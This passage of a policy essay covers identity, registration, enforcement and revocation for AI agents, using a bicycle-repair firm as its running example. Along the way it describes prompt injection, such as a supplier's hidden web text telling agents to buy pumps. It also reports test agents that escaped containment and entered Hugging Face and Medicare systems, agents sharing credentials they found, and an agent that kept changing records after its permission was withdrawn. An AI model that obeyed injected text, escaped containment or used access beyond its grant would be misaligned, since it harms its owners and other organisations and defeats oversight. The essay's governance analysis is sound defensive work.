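A company can give its own agents separate identities more easily than a website can arrange them for shoppers' agents, which it does not control. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that link an agent to its user. NIST accepts that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. An agent that runs under its owner's account on her computer poses a similar problem, because it inherits all of that account's access. She can reduce the risk by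 running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

MCP advises clients to request only the scopes they need, but they can still end up with broad tokens. If a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope on the server's general list. That list is meant to be minimal, but a careless operator may include every scope. When a client later requests more access, it also repeats its earlier scopes, so permissions accumulate. For example, an agent that first needs to read invoices and later needs to send emails will end up with a token for both.

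Even a careful designer may not know how narrow a scope should be. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when its actions are hard to predict, and how to handle information that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it. For instance, the repair firm's agent might be allowed to read both the staff rota and the bank payments, which together reveal each mechanic's hourly wage.

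A narrow scope also does little to limit an agent that finds another credential. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials and shared access information with one another. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession makes the sender prove that it also has a matching private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

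### Approval once or for every act

If the agent asked the owner to approve 40 actions a day, she would face 800 requests in a month of 20 working days and would probably stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. If the owner approves actions without reading the requests, her approvals are weak evidence of what she wanted.

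A single approval at the start, on the other hand, covers situations that the owner never considered. A reasonable compromise is for her to approve a plan, which some AI companies call a "flight plan", and for the agent to ask again only before departing from it. The repair firm might require fresh approval for a new supplier, a payment above $200 or a contract longer than a month. The request should describe the specific act, such as "pay Harbour Tyres $250 for ten tyres", because the owner can't properly judge a general request for "payment access".

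Agents can also ask for information partway through a task, which helps when an instruction is unclear. MCP calls this elicitation. But an agent could use it to ask for the owner's password and then impersonate her, so MCP warns against using it for sensitive information.

### When an agent delegates to another agent

The repair firm's agent might pass the tyre order to a second agent that specialises in tyres. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed that each such handover produce a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what. Under the proposal, permissions can become narrower at each handover but never broader. If the firm's agent let the tyre agent spend $200 at Harbour Tyres, the tyre agent could authorise a third agent to spend $50 there, but not $300.

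As with copies of a single agent, this rule does not limit total spending. Three agents with $200 each could together spend $600, so the payment service has to count all their spending against the original $500.

The proposal would let a tool verify the chain of signatures without consulting a register. This offline check is fast and keeps working if the register fails, but it cannot show what the other agents have spent or whether the owner has withdrawn her permission since the last signature. It therefore suits reading a parts catalogue better than making a payment.

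A chain also makes it harder to follow the owner's original intention. She might have asked for ten road-bike tyres, but the third agent receives only the instruction to spend $50 at Harbour. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry details of the original request along the chain. The payment service could then compare the final purchase with that request, at least on details that software can check.

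### NIST's guidance and current practice

On 27 October 2026, NIST set out ten principles for managing AI agents' identities in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are high, and the agent's actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter.

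The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or message. If the AI model decides whether it may pay a new supplier, such a message might persuade it to approve the payment. If the payment service checks a fixed list of approved suppliers instead, the message can't change which suppliers the agent may pay.

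NIST has widened the project since February, when it planned to cover only agents inside enterprises. It now also plans consumer demonstrations, which could help a shop dealing with an agent whose customer it doesn't know. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the February paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than starting afresh.

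NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans to publish a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. Until then, companies that set up agents can follow the principles and use OAuth, but they have no tested NIST design to copy.

All of this guidance is voluntary. According to a commentary on Mondaq, plaintiffs can be expected to cite it in negligence cases as evidence of what a careful company would do. That seems likely, though a court might hesitate to blame a company for falling short of a principle that, according to NIST, current technology cannot fully meet.

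The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends minimal access, single-use computers and a short list of permitted network addresses. It advises organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, so it offers less to a business whose systems an agent attacks. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises it for leaving victims exposed.

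There is little good data on how organisations manage agents' credentials. Mondaq reports that in a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, only 14.4 per cent of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. The rest may have given partial approval, and the figure does not show how many of them share passwords or leave old tokens active. Gravitee also benefits if companies worry about agent security.

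NIST drew on broader evidence, from public comments and its contacts with industry, but gives no percentages. It found that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns about credentials that last longer than their agents and about "identity drift", in which an agent becomes more capable but nobody reviews its permissions.

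### Why a valid token does not prove lawful authority

An AI agent's purchase may be legally unauthorised even if its token is genuine. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that technical authorisation does not establish that anyone validly granted the agent its authority.

Suppose a mechanic at the repair firm has an account with the payment service to refund customers. The service lets any account holder approve an agent, and he approves one to spend $500 a day on stock. When the agent orders parts from Northside, every technical check succeeds, even though the firm never authorized the mechanic to buy anything. The firm would probably have to pay Northside if it had led Northside to believe he could place orders, for example by paying for his earlier ones. Otherwise, Northside might have to recover the parts or claim against the mechanic.

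In its comments to NIST, Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, argues that verification must start with the person or organisation behind the agent. An identity check would confirm the mechanic's name but not his authority to buy stock for the firm. To confirm that authority, the payment service would need a list, approved by a director, of the people who may authorise agents.

The act itself may also be illegal. Suppose the owner validly allows her agent to send emails, and the agent uses them to agree with a rival shop's agent that both shops will charge $60 for a brake service. Each email is within the token's scope, but competition law generally forbids competitors to fix prices. The owner cannot authorise what she could not lawfully do herself.

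An order can meet the firm's conditions and still result from prompt injection. Northside might hide text on its website telling agents to buy $500 of bicycle pumps, and the firm's agent might obey. The supplier would be on the list and the amount within the limit, but Northside could hardly rely on an order it had obtained by deceit. If a stranger had planted the text, Northside would have a better claim to payment, because it would have accepted an apparently normal order in good faith.

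The October guidance classifies such a purchase as "instructed" because someone directed the agent to make it. The guidance reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed. This distinction helps researchers find out when agents go wrong by themselves, but it does not help a court decide whether the firm owes Northside money.

| Question | What a valid token shows | Further evidence |
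|---|---|---|
| Who approved the agent? | Which account gave the approval | A check on the person who used the account |
| Could that person bind the firm? | Nothing | A director's written permission; earlier dealings with the supplier |
| Did the agent follow its instructions? | That the act was within the token's scope | The instructions, and a record of what the agent read |
| Was the act lawful? | Nothing | The facts of the transaction and the law that applies |

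Some of this evidence could accompany the transaction. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes two new protocols. One, x401, lets an online service request proof of who authorised an agent's action and of that person's authority to sign. This could expose the mechanic's lack of authority if whoever issued the proof had checked with the firm. The other, the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, records the agreed terms, the governing law and how to resolve a dispute. It could help Northside and the firm take their dispute about the pumps to the right forum, but the firm could still deny that it had agreed to anything. The legal checks in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture are more ambitious, but to catch the price-fixing emails they would have to recognise an unlawful agreement from its wording.

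## Enforcing the conditions

A payment service can enforce a $500 limit by itself, because every payment goes through its system. Nobody is in as good a position to enforce a duty to register. The bicycle-repair firm could run an unregistered AI agent for months without the state finding out. Lawmakers who want firms to register their agents must therefore decide who will look for unregistered ones and what happens when someone finds one.

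### Five ways to enforce a duty to register

| Method | What happens if the repair firm's agent is unregistered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the deployer | The state fines the firm | The state has to find the firm first |
| Duty on counterparties to check | The state fines a cloud provider, bank or shop that deals with the agent, so they turn it away | Honest users bear the cost of the checks and of any mistakes |
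| Refusal of service | A business turns the agent away under its own policy | Another business may accept it |
| Liability | The firm pays more, or loses a legal protection, when something goes wrong | It comes after the harm, and a firm with no money has little to fear |
| Benefits for registering | The firm misses out on limited liability or cheaper insurance | People who want to stay hidden do not want the benefits |

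Fines work only if the state catches enough offenders. Suppose registration costs the repair firm $60 a year in fees and time, and the fine for not registering is $1,000. If the state catches one unregistered firm in 50 each year, ignoring the law costs the firm $20 a year on average. To make registration cheaper, the state would have to raise the fine above $3,000 or catch more than three firms in 50.

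Suppliers can refuse to deal with unregistered agents without waiting for the state to find them. If a few do, the firm's owner has to place those orders herself, which may soon cost her more than $60 of her time. AI companies already restrict their most sensitive capabilities in a similar way. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which give access to advanced capabilities only to users who pass identity checks and accept monitoring. Each company sets its own criteria, so one may accept a user the other has refused.

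Lawmakers could also make the right to sue depend on registration. Hadfield notes that a business must register with the state to be able to sue. A similar rule for agents might stop the repair firm from suing over any contract its unregistered agent made. If a supplier took the firm's money and sent no brake pads, the firm would have no remedy. The rule would cost the state almost nothing to run, but it would reward dishonest suppliers. A milder version would let the firm sue after it registered the agent late and paid a fee.

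Scholars disagree about whether benefits alone could bring in enough registrations. Werbach hopes a government mandate will not be needed, while *How to Count AIs* expects that it will. Even benefits that attract only honest firms would help indirectly, because once most of those firms have registered, a shop has more reason to suspect an unregistered agent.

### Hadfield's duty on buyers

Hadfield would enforce the registration of frontier AI models through the companies that buy them. A developer would register its model, and any business buying the model or a service based on it would have to check the register first. The state could fine a buyer that skipped the check. It already penalises employers that don't check whether a new worker is allowed to work, and banks that don't check whether a business customer is properly registered. She would impose the same duty on anyone who deals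 with an AI agent.

The plan gives developers a commercial reason to register, since they would otherwise lose customers. It also spreads the monitoring across thousands of businesses, so the state needs fewer inspectors. If the registrar suspended an entry, buyers would have to stop using the model.

That last effect depends on how often buyers check. A business that looks at the register once, when it signs an annual contract, could go on using a suspended model for months. Hadfield suggests that software might check the register each time a customer's program calls the model. The register would then have to answer millions of queries as quickly as the model does, and if it failed, businesses would have to stop work or skip the check. If the register issued certificates that lasted an hour, it would have far fewer queries to answer, and a suspension would still take effect within an hour.

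A large company that buys access to a model can afford these checks more easily than a small shop that sells an agent $40 worth of cables. The August 2026 proposal by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu lets the shop decide whether to check. A compromise would require a check only when an agent opens an account, buys on credit or rents a server.

The state also needs to penalise shops that refuse registered agents. If it only fines shops for admitting unregistered ones, a cautious shop will refuse every doubtful case. Employers have behaved this way. *Statement of Jessie Hahn* (Hahn, 2025), testimony to Congress for an immigrants' rights group, reports that some screen applicants before making an offer, or dismiss workers before they have had a chance to correct their records, although the rules forbid both. American law also prohibits employers from demanding more documents than necessary. A law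 on agents could similarly penalise groundless refusals and protect shops that relied in good faith on a wrong answer from the register.

### How often E-Verify is wrong

E-Verify is the US government's online service for checking whether a new employee may work in the country. The employer enters the worker's details, and the system compares them with Social Security records and, where necessary, immigration records. If the details do not match, the worker can contest the result. If the worker misses the deadline or loses, the system issues a final refusal and the employer is expected to dismiss the worker.

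All employers must complete a form about each new worker's status, but most do not have to use E-Verify. Hahn calculates that 13 per cent of employers had enrolled by 2022. The Independent later put the figure at about a fifth, using a higher count of enrolments and a lower count of employers.

The research company Westat has measured the system's mistakes for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs it. The first three estimates below come from USCIS's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation*, and the last two from its *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*.

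| Mistake | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised workers whom the system confirmed | 54% (plausible range 37–64%) | April–June 2008 |
| Authorised workers whom it did not confirm at first | 0.8% (0.6–1.0%) | April–June 2008 |
| Wrong initial findings of either kind | 4.1% (2.3–5.7%) | April–June 2008 |
| Authorised workers who had to clear up a mismatch | 0.3% | April–June 2010 |
| Final refusals that went to authorised workers | About 6% | Fiscal year 2009 |

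E-Verify missed more than half of the unauthorised workers it checked, but its overall error rate of 4.1 per cent hides this. Only about 6 per cent of the workers checked were unauthorised, so a system that confirmed everybody would have been wrong about 6 per cent of the time.

Most of the unauthorized workers E-Verify missed had used the details of a real person who was allowed to work. Those details matched official records, and E-Verify could not reliably tell that they belonged to someone else. Westat could not establish each worker's true status, so it estimated the error rates from a model, which is why the ranges are wide.

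The Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) warns against comparing the 6 per cent figure for final refusals with the 2008 rates, because the figure covers only workers whom the system rejected and leaves out those it wrongly confirmed. It may also be slightly too low, since USCIS reports that about 176,000 of 191,000 final refusals were correct, which would mean that nearly 8 per cent were wrong.

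These estimates are old, and USCIS has since added photographs from US passports and checks on some driving licences. Hahn, whose organisation opposes expanding the system, thinks error rates have fallen but says there are no current figures from outside reviewers. Jenks testified to the House of Representatives that employers ran 21.3 million checks in the first half of fiscal year 2025. The system confirmed 97.8 per cent of the workers almost immediately and another 0.19 per cent, or about 40,000 people, after a mismatch. But the 97.8 per cent includes any impostors who passed, so the miss rate could still be high.

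A wrongful refusal can be hard to correct. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that workers who used privacy requests to trace a faulty record waited 104 days on average in fiscal year 2009. Hahn adds that workers have no formal appeal against a final refusal. Citing Westat's figures for 2008, she also reports that 3.2 per cent of naturalised citizens received a mistaken mismatch, often because Social Security records did not show their new status, compared with 0.1 per cent of citizens born in the country.

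A register of AI agents could avoid some of these problems if agents signed their requests with a private key. Anyone who learns a worker's name and Social Security number can type them into a form, but copying the repair firm's public identifier would not let anyone impersonate its agent without that key. A thief who stole the key could still pass the check, and so could a fraudster who registered under someone else's name.

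Wrong refusals would probably have familiar causes, such as a firm's change of name or an entry that still listed last year's model. USCIS found that many workers lost their chance to correct a mistake because their employers never told them about the mismatch. Westat estimated that if employers had always told workers clearly, almost 99 per cent of final refusals would have been correct, instead of 94 per cent. A shop has even less reason than an employer to help an agent it has turned away, so the registry should notify the repair firm directly.

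### The comparison with banks

Hadfield's other model, the checks banks make on their customers, is harder to test because she gives no figures for what the checks cost or how much crime they prevent. *How to Count AIs* also compares identifying agents with these checks, which tie transactions to identifiable people to detect money laundering and fraud. It explains the purpose of the checks, but lawmakers would also need to know how well they work.

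The number of customers banks have checked, or of suspicious transactions they have reported, would not show whether the checks are worth the expense. A criminal whom one bank turns away may open an account at another, so that the first bank's check has cost money and prevented nothing. A check may also deter people who never apply and so never appear in any bank's records. Until someone has good estimates of both effects, the bank model supports the claim that compulsory checks are possible, but is only weak evidence that they are worth the expense.

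Hadfield and colleagues are themselves cautious about extending such checks across the economy, which they call "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". A bank can also spread the cost of a $5 check over years of business with the same customer, while a shop that pays for the same check to sell an agent $40 worth of cables loses an eighth of the price. The bank model therefore suits cloud accounts, which also last for months or years, better than single purchases.

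A duty to check users can do the most damage when companies cannot carry it out. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days.

### Ten million requests a day

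Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when it handles enough traffic. Suppose that 10 million agents each send one request to a group of online shops in a day, and that 1 per cent of these agents are unregistered. The check misses 5 per cent of the unregistered agents and wrongly refuses 0.1 per cent of the registered ones.

The check refuses 95,000 of the 100,000 unregistered agents and admits the other 5,000. It also refuses 9,900 of the 9.9 million registered agents, so about 9 per cent of its 104,900 refusals are mistakes.

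The proportion of mistakes depends heavily on how many agents are unregistered, even if the check itself does not change:

| Share unregistered | Unregistered agents admitted | Unregistered agents refused | Registered agents refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 950,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 51% |

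If nearly all agents are registered, more than half of those refused may be registered too. A shop that treats every refusal as evidence of fraud would then usually be wrong. With E-Verify's 2008 error rates and 1 per cent of agents unregistered, the check would do much worse, admitting 54,000 unregistered agents and refusing 79,200 registered ones. About 63 per cent of refusals would be mistakes.

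A second check would admit many of the registered agents that were wrongly refused, but it would also let in more unregistered ones. If it cleared nine in ten of those wrongly refused, only 990 registered agents would remain shut out. If it also missed 5 per cent of the unregistered agents that reached it, 4,750 more of them would get in, almost doubling the number of unregistered agents admitted. The second check would also have to be automatic, because if a person spent five minutes on each of the 104,900 refusals, the shops would need nearly 1,100 people working eight-hour days.

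An unregistered agent that is refused by one shop can also try others. If each shop's check independently misses 5 per cent of unregistered agents, an agent that tries 14 shops has a better than even chance of getting into at least one, and it could try them all within seconds. Shops could share warnings about agents they have refused, but then a registered agent refused by mistake at one shop would be flagged at all the others.

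These figures count a cable order and a server rental equally. Because a rented server can be used to do more harm, a cloud provider could reasonably apply a stricter check than a shop, even if it mistakenly refuses more honest customers.

### Penalties for frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will be able to fine large AI developers that do not register. The RAISE Act, which takes effect that day, bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the penalty at $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the costs. The regulator must first give the company notice and a hearing.

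| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to register, or registering false information | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Failing to publish required documents, report an incident or follow the company's own safety framework; making certain false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |
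| California's SB 53 | Violations of the state's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |

A fine of $1,000 a day is tiny for these companies. Even one that just meets the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million a year earns that much in about a minute. The state may be able to seek larger penalties instead. According to the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the attorney general can seek them when a developer fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document. A company could reply that the legislature set a separate, smaller penalty for this failure.

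Legislators cut those larger penalties by 90 percent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is the same for first and repeated violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists registration among the features that distinguish New York's law from California's.

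Publicity may matter more than the fines, because New York will publish a list of registered developers and a well-known company would be embarrassed to be missing from it. Buyers could also check the list before signing a contract, which would make Hadfield's plan easy to add, but they currently have no duty to do so. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself bring a business under the rules for developers.

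New York has not yet had a chance to enforce the Act. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, but a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reports. California's lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation, filed on 16 November, concerns inadequate safeguards, not a missing registration.

Victims cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but the Act leaves their other legal claims intact. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove its case.

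### Models and deployers out of reach

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for download. No seller or cloud provider has to approve each use, and the developer cannot recall the weights. New York can require a large developer to register before it releases such a model. But a criminal group that downloads and alters the model is unlikely to have $500 million in declared revenue, so it would probably not have to register as a large developer.

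Counterparties can still check some of these systems. If the repair firm runs an open-weight model on a computer in its workshop, a shop can ask for the agent's registration without knowing where the hardware is. Nobody outside the firm will check an agent that only sorts its stock lists, but there is little need to. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model only for internal use should have to verify the model's registration, and thinks the answer depends on the risks of such models. When she wrote, she considered open-weight models too small to count as frontier models, but lawmakers should not assume that this will remain true.

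A state may be unable to collect a fine from a deployer abroad even if it knows who the deployer is. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. A developer with no money or staff in the United States could ignore a penalty, though it would find it harder to ignore the loss of its American customers. Hadfield's duty on buyers has its clearest advantage over a fine on the developer in such cases. The duty has no effect on a foreign agent that deals only with foreign businesses, or on a developer that earns nothing from American buyers because it gives its models away.

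Refusals may also push agents towards businesses that make fewer checks. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary payment systems could use cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no way to reverse a transaction. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use cryptocurrencies unless a person has explicitly told them to. That could help when a well-meaning deployer's agent goes too far in pursuing its task, but it would do little to stop a deployer who deliberately gives the instruction or retrains an open-weight model to remove the restriction.

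### The 2026 break-ins

Some agents get into systems without asking permission, so no counterparty can check them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Biometric Update describes both incidents and adds that Anthropic's systems also reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access during a test.

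The companies behind these agents were well known, and a register would not have kept the agents out, because an intruder does not present its identifier. The duty on buyers would not have applied either, since the companies were still testing the systems and had not sold them.

Registration could have helped afterwards, when the victims needed to know whom to contact and whom to hold responsible. A register that linked test systems to their developers might have shortened the search that led from Hugging Face to OpenAI. New York's law partly meets this need by requiring each large developer to name three contacts. But the state will leave their names off the public list, so a victim would have to go through the regulator to reach them.

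The regulator might not hear about such a break-in from the developer. New York's 72-hour reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents". Most of the definition concerns incidents that cause death or injury, or catastrophes that harm more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that entered a health statistics site and read a few files might meet none of these conditions. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system would be simpler to apply, and the regulator would learn about small failures before a large one.

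Preventing such entries depends mainly on how developers contain the agents they test and how well other organisations protect their systems. According to Biometric Update's summary of his work, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that when a model combines serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure, developers should notify a regulator in confidence, assess the risks and limit access. He argues that the danger begins when a sufficiently capable model is released, before anyone has committed an offence. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents happened before release, so these measures may need to start even earlier.

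One provision of the RAISE Act does apply during testing. Large developers must publish how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight, and the state can penalise a company that breaks its published framework. A developer that promised to keep its test agents off the internet and failed could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer that made a vaguer promise would be at less risk of a penalty, so the regulator will need to check what these frameworks leave out.

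## Suspending and withdrawing permission

Stopping an AI agent that breaks its conditions may require withdrawing several things. The bicycle-repair firm's agent might appear on a register, operate under a state licence, use a server that the firm rents and hold a token for the payment service. Different people control each of these, and ending one does not end the others.

### Four ways to withdraw permission

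| Step | Who can take it | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking the registry entry | The registrar | Dealings with businesses that must check the register | The program itself, and dealings with anyone who does not check |
| Cancelling the licence | The licensing authority | The lawfulness of running the agent | The server, if the provider has not heard, and the firm's duty to pay for it |
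| Ending the contract | The firm or the provider, as its terms allow | The firm's claim to future service | Any password or key that the provider forgets to cancel |
| Revoking the credential | Whoever issued it | Access with that credential | Other credentials, the contract, and work that a business has already accepted |

Suppose the cloud provider ends the contract by letter on Monday but leaves the agent's API key active. The agent can still use the server on Tuesday, although the firm no longer has any claim to it. A letter can end a platform's consent, as Facebook's did for Power Ventures, without changing what the platform's software accepts. Conversely, if the firm's owner revokes the agent's payment token, the agent cannot pay, but the firm still owes the rent until the contract ends.

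*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a firm may remain bound by orders its AI agent places after losing its authority, if the supplier acts in good faith and has not heard of the withdrawal. The article proposes sending a message about each withdrawal to the software of every business that deals with the agent, and agreeing in advance that this message counts as notice. A change on a public register would count as notice to strangers only if legislation provided for it.

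### Registration as an off-switch

A duty on businesses to check registrations would also make the register what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The registrar could suspend an agent's entry, cutting it off from its suppliers, customers and banks, without finding the computer it runs on. Hadfield would have the registrar suspend agents that break the law or whose training falls short of legal standards. She expects the threat of suspension to encourage better training, because an agent that nobody will deal with earns nothing. She gives another reason to suspend AI models. One developer might disclose a dangerous ability that others have not yet tested for, and the registrar could then quickly halt deployment.

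The agent keeps running, so the switch does not prevent a break-in. Suspending a model also affects far more people than suspending one agent. If the registrar suspended the model behind the repair firm's agent, every other firm whose agent used that model would also have to stop, however it had behaved.

### How many calls get through

A token usually works until it expires, so a business that never checks its status will still accept it after the owner withdraws permission. Suppose an agent makes two calls a second and its token lasts 15 minutes. If the owner withdraws permission just after the agent receives a new token, the agent can make 1,800 more calls (2 calls per second × 900 seconds). If the business checks the token's status every 30 seconds, the agent can make at most 60.

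| Method | Longest delay | Most calls after withdrawal | Checks or renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, no status check | 15 minutes | 1,800 | 96 |
| 5-minute token, no status check | 5 minutes | 600 | 288 |
| Status check every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | 2,880 |
| Status check every 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 | 17,280 |
| Status check at every call | Almost none | Almost none | 172,800 |

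These figures leave out the time a message takes to travel. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a program that screens agents' requests and measured a delay of at most 5.2 seconds with checks every five seconds, so the allowance for travel time can be small.

Checking a million such agents every 30 seconds takes about 33,000 queries a second, and checking every call takes two million. Each check over the network also makes the agent wait. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that tokens lasting five minutes avoid a check at every transaction but delay the agent whenever it has to renew one.

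It makes sense to check more often where a late refusal would do more harm, as with payments. *Provable Authority* (2026), a vendor's proposal, would set a maximum age for each piece of evidence according to the risk of the transaction.

Another approach is to limit the damage a delay can do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation largely unsolved for agents that pass permissions along a chain, and suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations. A token valid for 20 payments allows at most 20 after permission is withdrawn, however long the delay. The repair firm's $500 daily limit has a similar effect, since 1,800 calls cannot spend more than the limit.

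### If the register stops answering

A business that cannot reach the register has to decide whether to keep admitting agents. *Sovereign Execution Broker* was designed to refuse all agents once its last stored status had expired, and it did so in all 1,000 tests of a lost connection. Refusing is safer when an agent's permission has been revoked, but it also blocks every lawful agent.

Suppose a register fails for an hour while a million agents each make two calls a second. If businesses refuse calls once an agent's status is 30 seconds old, they will turn away more than seven billion calls. If they admit everyone instead, and the registrar had struck off 100 agents just before the failure, those agents can make up to 720,000 calls. For catalogue searches, admitting everyone is clearly better. For payments or access to dangerous equipment, 720,000 unauthorised calls could be much worse than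 an hour's delay.

Businesses could therefore set different rules for different actions. During a register outage, the shop might let known agents read prices and place small orders, but refuse new accounts and large payments. The registrar can make outages less damaging by keeping several copies of the register and regularly sending businesses a signed list of withdrawn entries. A business with yesterday's list can still recognise an agent that lost its registration last week.

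### A notice that arrives and changes nothing

Even a notice that arrives promptly may have no effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) examined a system in which eight gateways guarded files and a database. When someone withdrew permission, a server sent signed notices to two receivers, each supposed to inform four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver from passing its notice on.

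That receiver had acknowledged and stored the notice, so to the sender the revocation appeared to have succeeded. But of the 225 calls, 112 reached the receiver's four gateways, which admitted them all. The other four gateways refused every call. The result was the same in all 30 rounds of the experiment and on a second, separately built set of machines. The failure rate was about 50 per cent because the researchers sent about half the calls to the gateways that failed, so it is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice.

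In a further test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after its permission was withdrawn. When notice of the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the researchers blocked the notice, the agent made 344 successful calls, which changed files or database records 145 times.

Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues a notice and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the notice; the gateways enforce it; and the forbidden effects stop. They prove that someone who sees only the first four stages cannot tell a successful revocation from a failed one. A registrar should therefore ask each gateway to confirm that it has begun refusing the agent, and check afterwards that nothing got through. These checks still give no assurance about gateways the registrar doesn't know about.

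### Users and unfinished work

On Wednesday the repair firm's agent schedules a payment to Harbour Tyres for Friday. If the owner revokes the agent's token on Thursday, the payment may still go through, because the payment service has already accepted it and may not check the token again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes several things that can remain in effect after revocation, including queued messages, reservations and tasks the agent has passed to others. In the paper's simulated tests, a scheduled action still took effect when the controller only sent a cancellation or only withdrew the underlying authority. It failed when the system due to carry it out also had an instruction to refuse it.

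Stopping everything connected with the agent can interrupt unrelated work. If the repair firm's agent has delegated an order to a tyre agent that also works for another shop, disabling the tyre agent would interrupt the other shop's business. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing only the particular delegation, so that an agent with another valid source of authority can keep working. Zhu and Wang add that the tyre agent must then explicitly switch to the other shop's authority. Otherwise it might finish the repair firm's order under a permission that no longer exists.

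They would also have the system report one of three results: the old authority can no longer trigger any action, it still can, or it is not known which. Treating silence as success would be a mistake, because a business that does not reply may still be about to make a payment.

The law or the contract should settle in advance what happens to the people affected. Completed purchases should normally stand, since the shop has already sent the goods. The firm's owner should receive a list of unfinished tasks and be able to complete or cancel each one herself. She also needs access to her own data, so a provider that suspends the agent should not lock her out of the server that holds the firm's stock records.

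### From a warning to revocation

Many breaches do not justify stopping an agent altogether. Where termination would cause significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing the agent's scope instead. Its proposal also lets the parties agree on periods for notice and repair. The following ladder applies the same idea to a public register.

| Measure | Grounds | Effect on the repair firm |
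|---|---|---|
| Warning | A late update to the entry; a small mistake that caused no loss | The agent carries on, and the firm has a date by which to correct the fault |
| Narrower scope | Repeated breaches of one kind; an untested new model version | The agent can read prices and accounts but cannot pay |
| Suspension | Good evidence of serious harm; a stolen key; nobody answers at the registered address | The agent makes no new transactions until a fixed date, unless the registrar renews the suspension |
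| Revocation | A fraudulent application; serious breaches that continue after suspension | The entry ends, and the firm must apply again |

The registrar should not have to go through these steps in order. If a key is stolen, the registrar should suspend permission within seconds, even if the firm has done nothing wrong. But a missed update should not lead to revocation just because the registry's software offers no other option. Some grounds are specific to AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists an agent copying itself without registering the copy, and a learning update that nobody authorised.

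### Fair procedure

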